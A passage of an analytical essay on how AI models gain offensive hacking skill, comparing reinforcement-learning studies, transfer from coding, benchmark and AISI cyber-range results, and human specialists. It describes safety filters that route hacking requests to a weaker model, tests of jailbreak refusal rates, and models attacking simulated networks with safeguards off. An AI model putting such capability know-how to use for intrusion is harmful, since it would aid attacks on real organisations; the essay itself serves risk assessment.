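| Normann and colleagues | 4 billion | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12 Linux tasks, ten attempts each | 40.8 | 93.3 |

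Cyber-Zero's model improved at least as much by imitating made-up sessions as CTF-Dojo's model did by imitating real ones, so real, machine-checked break-ins can't have been essential to the gain. Cyber-Zero still had a weaker check, because a simulated attempt had to end with the known flag. The published solutions also exist only because people had solved the tasks on real systems. CTF-Dojo came close with about a twentieth as many examples, which suggests that a model learns more from a real success than from a simulated one, although the two sets of examples differ in other ways too.

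A model that learns by copying solutions mostly learns methods that people already know. To surpass the best specialists, it would have to find methods that nobody has written down and test them on a real system. Cyber-Zero therefore weakens the case that a model needs checkable practice to reach a decent level, but it has little bearing on what it takes to surpass people.

Kong and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning directly. Their model initially solved one of 33 tasks on AutoPenBench and three of 40 on Cybench, and training it to imitate the steps in more than 500 expert solutions did not improve either score. Reinforcement learning on the same solutions, with a reward for choosing the expert's next command, raised the scores to three and five. Reinforcement learning through live practice alone raised them to three and four, and combining the two kinds raised them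 to eight and six. The results favour reinforcement learning, but a gain of three tasks on Cybench could be largely due to chance. Some Cybench tasks also come from Hack The Box, a training site that supplied expert solutions for the study, and Kong and colleagues describe no check for overlap between the training solutions and the test tasks.

In the Linux study, imitation raised the success rate from 40.8 to 79.2 percent, and reinforcement learning added another 14 points. Before reinforcement learning, the model often ran out of rounds on two of the tasks because it tried too few passwords or didn't finish a multi-step attack in time. Afterwards it solved both every time. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more efficient with methods it had already seen, which is useful but far from discovering new ones. The tasks were also modest by professional standards. A penetration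 tester, someone who breaks into systems at their owners' request, solved about 75 percent of them at roughly five minutes each.

The cipher result is less certain than it looks. Muzsai and colleagues give a starting score of 35 percent in their introduction, but their results table implies 10 percent. The lower figure matches the untrained model's score on the full set of test puzzles, which includes hard ones, so 35 percent may be the fairer comparison for a result on easy puzzles. The trained model was also unreliable, and even its most consistent version solved only 24 percent of the puzzles at least five times in eight attempts.

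Small models may have more to gain from practice than large ones. OpenAI ran a comparable experiment to find out how dangerous someone could make its open model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks. Even after this practice, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

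These results are consistent with the first step of the argument, but none of these studies tests it fully. Wei's law is about how much easier training becomes when results are easier to check. Testing that would require a comparison with similar models trained with similar effort on a task that is hard to check, and these researchers trained models only on hacking.

### Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

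A model that has practised on puzzles is dangerous only if its skill carries over to other systems. Researchers call this transfer. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on training attackers and defenders in simulated networks, distinguishes tests on the training problem itself, on new problems of the same kind, and on problems of a different kind. According to the paper, reinforcement learning researchers typically test only on the training problem.

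CTF-Dojo removed any training task that also appeared in its tests, and the model it trained still improved on all three test sets. But about 21 of the roughly 37 additional tasks the model solved came from the easiest set, written for high-school students. On 192 university-level tasks, its score rose only from 4.7 to 10.4 percent.

Muzsai and colleagues tested their cipher model on picoCTF, a collection of 120 puzzles of many kinds. The version trained without hints gained one percentage point, while versions that received hints during training gained 11 points and reached 18 percent. The test was hard because 95 of the 120 puzzles came with files that the agent couldn't handle well. On a multiple-choice exam in cryptography, only the version trained first with hints and then without them improved noticeably, by 15 points. The two tests suggest that some skill carries over, but that how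 much depends on small changes in training.

Normann and colleagues give the clearest picture because they left one family of security mistake out of the training. On the ten test tasks from families the model had practised, it succeeded in all 100 attempts, although the passwords, file names and other details were new. It succeeded in two of ten attempts on the omitted family, which involved escaping from a container to the computer that runs it. In all eight failed attempts it recognised the opening, and it usually gained administrator rights inside a container, but it then repeated the same few actions until it ran out of rounds.

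Further practice did not help the model on new systems and eventually hurt it. Between the 300th and the 1,000th adjustment, its success on the practice systems stayed high, but its success on new ones fell from 90 to 87 percent. With the bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, success on new systems fell from a peak of 90 percent to 75. The model was fitting itself too closely to the systems it trained on, and more attempts at the same ten families could only make that worse. The invented company's 144,000 attempts a day would be worth much less spread across ten kinds of task than across ten thousand.

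Every system in the Linux test also had a way in. A real attacker often faces a computer with no mistake to find. The study doesn't measure whether the model would notice this and give up, or instead report a flaw that isn't there.

One comparison in the same study suggests that practice is not the only source of skill. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with nearly eight times as many parameters, solved the unpractised container task in all ten attempts without the researchers' training.

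## How much of the skill comes from learning to code and reason

Gemma solved the container task without any of the researchers' training, which points to a rival explanation of AI's hacking skill. On this view, models mostly learn to hack by learning to write and debug code, reason through problems and work for hours without help. Developers train models heavily on coding because tests can check code automatically, and the skills carry over to hacking.

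The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the skill comes from hacking practice, a developer who leaves hacking tasks out of training should get a model that codes well and hacks badly. If it transfers from coding, a model that codes well will also hack well even without those tasks, and the developer can only control who gets to use it. Verifier's law could be true in either case, but if the skill transfers, hacking comes early because it is close to coding, and it matters less how easily hacking itself can be checked.

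### Why coding skill would carry over

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic searches for unknown flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and ask the model to find a vulnerability. Much like a programmer tracking down an ordinary bug, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess, sometimes with a debugger.

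One of the flaws Mythos Preview found this way was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame, and it also uses one very high number to mean "no slice here". Ordinary videos never have enough slices to reach that number, but a specially made one could, and FFmpeg would then write outside its own memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed this for 16 years. Anyone who understands what the number is for can see the problem, and understanding that is a programming skill. Carlini and colleagues doubt, however, that anyone could easily turn this flaw into a working exploit.

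Machine checking helps even a model that has never practised hacking, because the model can use a sanitizer during the search to check whether a guess was right. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

Transfer can also explain why hacking ability seems to jump. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, Mythos Preview scored 82.0 percent, 16.6 points more than Opus 4.6, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Suppose those scores were the chances of getting each step of a ten-step exploit right. The chance of completing the exploit would rise from about 1.4 percent (0.654^10) to about 14 percent (0.82^10), so a moderate general improvement would make success about ten times as likely. The actual jump was bigger, since Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had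 found in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

### What Anthropic and AISI say about the cause

Anthropic attributes that jump to transfer from other skills. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability was "a downstream consequence" of the model getting better at coding, reasoning and working on its own. They add that this progress also made it better at patching flaws. Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security, which fits this explanation.

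This contradicts Millidge's account, in which Anthropic applied reinforcement learning to software engineering and then to cybersecurity. He was speculating from outside the company, while Carlini and colleagues work there. But "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training. A model that practises on thousands of software tasks will probably get some that involve security bugs, and the company may not think of those as hacking practice. Anthropic also has some reason to prefer its version, which presents the ability as something it discovered rather than set out to build.

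The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the same explanation after testing a second company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest isolated hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI concluded Mythos Preview's ability was not a one-off, and that such skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

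Two companies reached the same level at about the same time, as we would expect if hacking skill transfers from coding and reasoning. The same would have happened if both had started training on hacking tasks that year, which is plausible because AI companies tend to adopt the same methods quickly. AISI's scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only what a finished model can do.

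Plotting many models' hacking scores against their general ability would be more informative, because it would show whether models with hacking practice score above the trend. Dean's forecast assumes that hacking skill closely tracks general ability but doesn't test this. Even a strong correlation could be misleading, because the companies that spend the most on coding can also afford to spend the most on hacking.

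### What direct practice adds

Xiaomi and the academic groups made small models better at hacking by training them on hacking tasks, which is the best evidence that practice matters. General coding and reasoning ability alone can't explain those gains.

Most of the tests resembled the practice tasks, though, and OpenAI's gpt-oss still trailed o3 after this kind of training. Practice improved hacking in these studies, but it did not make up for starting with a weaker model.

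### A strong model without the hacking practice

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, comes closer to a test of the two predictions. Its *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill it has there probably comes from general improvement. The card compares it with Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, and with Mythos 5, a stronger successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests with its safeguards off.

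The last column below, calculated from Anthropic's figures, gives Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 as a share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. For Firefox, that is (131 − 22) / (221 − 22), or 55 percent.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a memory flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities reached, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
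| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at exploiting them. It is still far better at exploiting them than Opus 4.8, with six times as many Firefox exploits and about fifty times as many complete exploits on ExploitBench.

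Opus 5's record on longer operations is mixed. It closed less than half of the gap on CyScenarioBench, a test made by the security company Irregular that includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker. On AISI's simulated networks, an early version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software, it got to step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. AISI's networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody responds to the intruder. General skill at long computer tasks may be enough to attack such networks but not to beat an opponent who reacts.

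Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 less than four weeks before Opus 5, and Sonnet 5's *System Card* (2026) also attributes any hacking skill to general ability rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3 percent of the CyScenarioBench operations. It is also weaker than the Opus models on almost everything else. If Anthropic's statements are accurate, general ability can explain why one of these models wrote 99 exploits and the other none, but targeted practice can't.

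### Why Opus 5 still lags at exploits

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes Opus 5's weakness at exploits as deliberate, because the company avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes part of the weakness to this choice.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills like exploit development. If Mythos Preview came that close to Mythos 5 without explicit hacking practice, the lack of such practice doesn't obviously explain why Opus 5 falls short. Either the Mythos models had more relevant practice than "not explicitly" suggests, or they are stronger in some general way that matters for exploits.

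There is evidence that both practice and general ability matter. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 in AI research and on many general tests, which suggests that Mythos 5's lead in hacking comes from practice. However, the smaller of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models kept up with the larger one at reproducing bugs but not at exploiting them, so a long exploit may simply need a bigger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model still substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's hacking tests.

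Opus 5 may also have had unintended help from its training data, which runs to May 2026 and includes text generated by other models. Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws in the test by then, so published write-ups could have given the model part of an answer. Carlini and colleagues warn about this problem with tests built on known flaws, and OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench because of it. The problem is less likely to affect the OSS-Fuzz result, because Anthropic asks the model to find flaws in fully patched programs without hints about the target.

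### When two versions differ only in their safeguards

Companies often offer a powerful model in a standard version and a more permissive one for approved security work. Comparing the two shows differences in how often they refuse, which may look like differences in skill.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, with identical weights. In Fable 5, one program screens all traffic for signs of hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. In most products, Opus 4.8 then handles the blocked requests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 took over so consistently on its hacking tests that Fable 5 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, so it published no separate scores for Fable 5.

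Fable 5 would probably produce about 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench, the same as Opus 4.8, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. Someone who didn't know that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had identical training might credit the difference to hacking practice.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is trickier to assess because OpenAI trained some of the refusals into the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's published results for Astra's hacking ability come from Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders wider access, not from the default version. A tester who used only the default versions could conclude that Astra is worse at hacking than Sol, although OpenAI's own tests show it is much better.

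### An attempt to hold the skill down

If learning to code makes a model much better at hacking, a developer who wants only the coding skill has to counteract that effect. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to reduce certain hacking abilities while leaving others alone.

Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6 at most things. The Decoder described a big leap in coding, and the model's score on a test of reasoning about office documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 percent. But its hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, according to the summary of the system card in thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. On AISI's hardest isolated tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 percent, 20 percentage points below Mythos Preview.

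On its face, this is the best evidence that coding and hacking skill can be separated, but it is hard to know how much the intervention contributed. Nobody outside Anthropic can see what Opus 4.7 would have scored without it, and Opus 4.7 was generally weaker than Mythos Preview, so it would probably have trailed at hacking anyway. If the training made the model less willing to hack without reducing its knowledge, the flat score would again measure refusals rather than skill.

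The experiment also fits poorly with the idea that hacking skill comes only from practice on hacking tasks. If that were true, Anthropic could have left those tasks out of training and had nothing to reduce. The company presumably tried to reduce the skill because it expected the skill to rise even without hacking tasks.

Anthropic left hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the model still got better at hacking. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets in which it found a flaw doubled in one generation. If Anthropic had also suppressed Opus 4.8's hacking skill, part of that increase would only be a recovery from that. Anthropic now relies on blocking requests. Opus 5's safeguards stop it from writing exploits for ordinary users but let it look for flaws in source code, because customers want help writing secure programs. That demand also makes it hard to remove the skill altogether, since a model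 that can't recognise a security flaw can't help a programmer avoid one.

### Which prediction the evidence favours

The evidence suggests fairly strongly that skill at finding flaws carries over from learning to code and reason. Anthropic says it left hacking practice out of Opus 5's training, yet the model finds flaws about as often as Anthropic's best hacking model at the time.

The evidence favours transfer less strongly for writing exploits. General improvement took Anthropic's models from almost no working exploits to a great many. But Opus 5 wrote 131 Firefox exploits in July, fewer than the 181 Mythos Preview had written in April on what appears to be the same test. If missing practice explains the gap, Anthropic delayed the most dangerous part of the skill by at least a few months by leaving that practice out. That gives defenders some time to patch, but much less than we would expect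 if the skill came mainly from practice.

These conclusions rest heavily on one company's account of its own training. A proper test would train two copies of a leading model that differ only in whether they practise on hacking tasks, and would run both without safeguards. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is not such a test, because they differ in other ways too. If the copy without practice coded equally well but stayed poor at exploits, that would overturn much of the case for transfer.

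Transfer changes the four-step argument but doesn't defeat it. Hacking would still be among the first fields where AI surpasses people, but partly because it benefits from progress in coding, which developers can check and have strong commercial reasons to improve. How hacking compares with persuasion or laboratory science then depends on how much those fields benefit too. Transfer also means that a company can't avoid improving its models' hacking skill simply by not working on hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* argues that if general advances are driving the gains, the risk may rise even with models that nobody has optimised for attack.

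## How well AI systems hack, measured against skilled people

Leading models have become far better at hacking in under three years. It is harder to establish how they compare with skilled people, because most tests compare models only with one another or with an estimate of how long the work would take a professional.

### The benchmarks that models have used up

In early 2024 the best models solved about 10 percent of the puzzles in Cybench. Irregular reports that most models still scored below 25 percent late that year, and that the steep rise to 82 percent came in the second half of 2025. Because the puzzles are public, their solutions may have been in the models' training data, and Irregular lowered some older scores to correct for this.

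Irregular also keeps a private set of tasks, which models can't have memorised. The hard ones require a model to find flaws and write exploits from start to finish. Leading models scored near zero on them until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late autumn, so the improvement on Cybench was not just memorisation. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models, though. The only comparison with people is Irregular's judgment that the tasks need advanced or expert skill.

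Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the agents of David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered the tests "useless".

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the flaws before. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the rebuilt test. OpenAI gives no score for human exploit writers on either version, so 39 percent could be well above or well below what a good exploit writer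 would score in the same time.

### Contests and bug bounties

Live capture-the-flag contests compare people and AI more directly, because both attempt the same new puzzles under the same time limit. In one of the hardest contests of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93 percent of the human competitors. The team ranked third in the world came 24th, and the seventh-ranked team came 26th.

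GPT-5 therefore did better than the great majority of competitors in a contest that attracts very good ones, but it was not superhuman at the contest, since 24 entrants beat it. Finishing close to a top team is also less impressive than it looks, because a team ranked third in the world that finishes 24th has performed below its usual level or sent few of its members. Much stronger models have come out since, and one of them would probably place higher.

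In bug-bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in their real products. This is closer to ordinary security work than solving contest puzzles, which always have a solution that their author has tested. XBOW, a company developing an AI penetration tester, says its agent reached first place in 2025 on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes. Irregular points out that expert researchers had long dominated that ranking.

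The claim comes from XBOW, which has a product to promote. A participant can climb a leaderboard by filing many valid reports, and an agent can search a large number of websites day and night, so XBOW's agent could come first without finding any flaw that a top specialist would have missed. The ranking is good evidence that AI can find more flaws than specialists on real targets, but weak evidence that it is more skilled.

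### AISI's graded tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute grades its isolated hacking tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of the 70 tasks that it uses to compare old and new models:

| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
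| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

The tasks include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking ciphers, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each model usually gets five attempts at each task.

No model could complete any of AISI's expert hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It scored a few points lower in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5. These scores are somewhat noisy because there are few expert tasks.

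AISI's tiers reflect who ought to be able to solve a task, and AISI gives no success rate for actual people, so a score of 73 percent on expert tasks does not mean that the model is 73 percent as good as an expert. Someone with ten years in web security might fail most of the cipher tasks, while the model is tested on everything. The models very likely have a wider range of skills than any single specialist by now, but the tiers don't show whether they are better than specialists in the specialists' own fields.

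The cost comparison favors AI much more strongly. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models solved on every attempt. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If a junior tester costs $50 an hour, $15.17 pays for 18 minutes of work and $0.28 pays for 20 seconds. These are probably among the easier tasks, since the models solved them every time, but an attacker would otherwise need a large staff for this kind of work.

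### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI also tracks a time horizon for hacking, which is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a fixed success rate. Testers measure a task's length by estimating how long it would take a specialist. A model that solves 80 percent of one-hour tasks, and fewer of the longer ones, has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour, even if it finishes those tasks in five minutes.

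AISI first found that this horizon was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026, with newer models included, it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months amounts to about 2.8-fold growth in a year, and doubling every five months amounts to about 5.3-fold.

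The trend is more useful for measuring how fast models improve than for comparing them with people. By construction, a specialist can do every task in the set if given the estimated time. The horizon could therefore rise for years, as models handle more of the work specialists can do, without showing that a model had done something specialists can't. Measuring the horizon also requires tasks long enough that the best model fails them, and AISI was running short of those. Isolated tasks rarely take a specialist more than a day or two, so AISI turned to whole networks.

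### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network for safely carrying out multi-step attacks. AISI's range The Last Ones copies a small company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. A newer version did better, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system:

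| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In an earlier count, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, from gentic news. An early version of Claude Opus 5 completed an AISI attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. That test was probably also The Last Ones, which would make this the best result on that range.

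The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly than the number of full completions. The April version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI stopped every run at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

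In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of AISI's Cooling Tower range, so its failed runs didn't show how well it could attack the industrial controls. The newer version completed the whole range in three of ten attempts.

The only figure for human performance is the estimate that The Last Ones would take people 20 hours. AISI does not report timing anyone on the range, and it gives no success rate for specialists. Because AISI built a chain of weaknesses into the network, a competent team would presumably finish it nearly every time, which would mean that the models were less reliable than people in April. But a model can try again. If each attempt independently has a 60 percent chance of success, three attempts give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. On a live network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders. AISI's ranges at that point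 had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cybersecurity. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

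The main change from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. It also added proper defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate networks for corporate, management and research systems, a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

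The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details, internet access or human help. The one objective AISI gave them was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief administrator account in the research network. As with a flag, a computer can check the answer at once.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
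| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave the five-hour figure, but the median run took nearly three times as long.

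GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, the chance of a perfect record would be less than one in twenty. The runs don't show how reliable it would be on other networks, because all twelve used the same one, and any peculiarity that made that network easier to hack would have helped every time.

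AISI was at least as struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on earlier ranges. The small models in the academic studies mostly became more efficient at methods people had already written down. If AISI's description is right, the strongest models have gone beyond that, though a specialist would have to judge how original any one technique was.

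### What made Zero Energy easier than a real company

The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach internal servers from their starting machine, although they were supposed to compromise other machines first. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", meaning that testers assume the intruder already has a foothold. The range was still not easy, since the models had no passwords and GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably benefited from the same mistake, failed every time. But the successful runs show very little about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI will fix the mistake in the next version and test both starting positions.

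Several other conditions also helped the attacker:

- AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions would not behave this way.
- Nobody was watching. The monitoring software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to it.
- AISI had to turn off some of Windows' protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they didn't work well on simulated machines.
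- The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. The test therefore didn't measure attacks on the cloud providers that most organisations now rely on for logging in and for much of their security. But a real company has forgotten servers, careless employees and accounts nobody has closed, all of which help an intruder. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

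AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. This is fair for the models' general skill but less obviously true of the headline result, since some runs might have succeeded only because of the router mistake and the missing protections. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could escape a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

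No one has published a specialist's time for Zero Energy. The closest thing to a human result is a second-hand report in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites a summary according to which the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. But reviewing a design is different from attacking the finished network, and reviews can miss things, as AISI's own did with the router mistake. The five months that many reports compare with the five hours is how long it took to build the range, and people also take longer to build a network than to break into it.

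### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI had already decided that GPT-6 Astra was in a new class. Its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways in which a model can reach the Critical level for hacking, and either is enough:

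1. The model can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
2. The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its earlier models had reached at most High, the level below, which none had reached before February.

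The main evidence came from tests led by human experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Such exploits are valuable, and few people can write them. However, OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems, so the decision involved some judgment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none of the hardest challenges Irregular set it.

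Zero Energy, three months later, fits the second condition well. The models received only a goal and devised the attack themselves. The starting mistake and the absence of defenders weaken the match, but the result makes OpenAI's decision look sound.

Neither condition requires the model to be better than people. The threshold depends on what a model can do unaided, and a few specialists can already do what the first condition describes. A model as good as a strong professional team could reach Critical and still be worse than the best people. OpenAI worries about such a model because it would let people without that skill carry out attacks, and might cause harm itself if it acted outside its instructions. Calling Astra "Critical" therefore means that it is dangerous, and doesn't imply that it is superhuman at hacking.

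### Where AI beats specialists

AI's advantage is clearest on cost. Models can do the routine tasks they solve reliably for a few dollars or a few cents, so much less than a professional's wages that the exact wage hardly matters. This low cost lets AI work at high volume, which is why an AI agent could top a bug-bounty leaderboard.

The best evidence on success comes from small, well-defined tasks. GPT-5 beat most of the specialists in its contest. The small Linux model that Normann and colleagues trained did better than one penetration tester on a dozen simple tasks, mostly of kinds it had practised. Neither result shows AI beating the best human specialists, though it would be surprising if the models of late 2026 were still far from doing so on contest puzzles.

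AI's skill at finding unknown flaws in source code is harder to compare with people's. Models have found flaws that people had missed for many years, including the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, and they can search far more code than a human team could. But FFmpeg's reviewers did not spend those 16 years looking for that flaw, and nobody knows whether a first-rate researcher would have found it after a month on the same files. We can therefore conclude only that AI finds more flaws per dollar and per day. It may well find subtler ones too, but a list of its successes can't establish that.

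No fair comparison with people exists for attacks on whole networks. AISI could make one by hiring teams of penetration testers and giving them the same starting point, goal and tools as the models. None of the testers could come from SpecterOps, whose staff know the range's design. AISI would need many teams, because a person who has solved the range can't attempt it afresh as a model can. The teams would also want to use AI, as many professionals now do, and banning it would test them under conditions they no longer work in.

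Even without that experiment, AI is very probably cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a specialist paid $100 an hour would have to take over the network in less than two hours to match it. No one knows whether a good team would succeed as often as the model or take less than 15 hours.

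## Whether AI became superhuman at persuasion just as early

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post, which added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. His prediction challenges the third step of the argument about hacking. If AI learned to out-persuade the best human persuaders as early as it learned to out-hack the best hackers, then ease of checking can't be the only thing that decides which field comes first, because no machine can check in seconds whether somebody has changed their mind.

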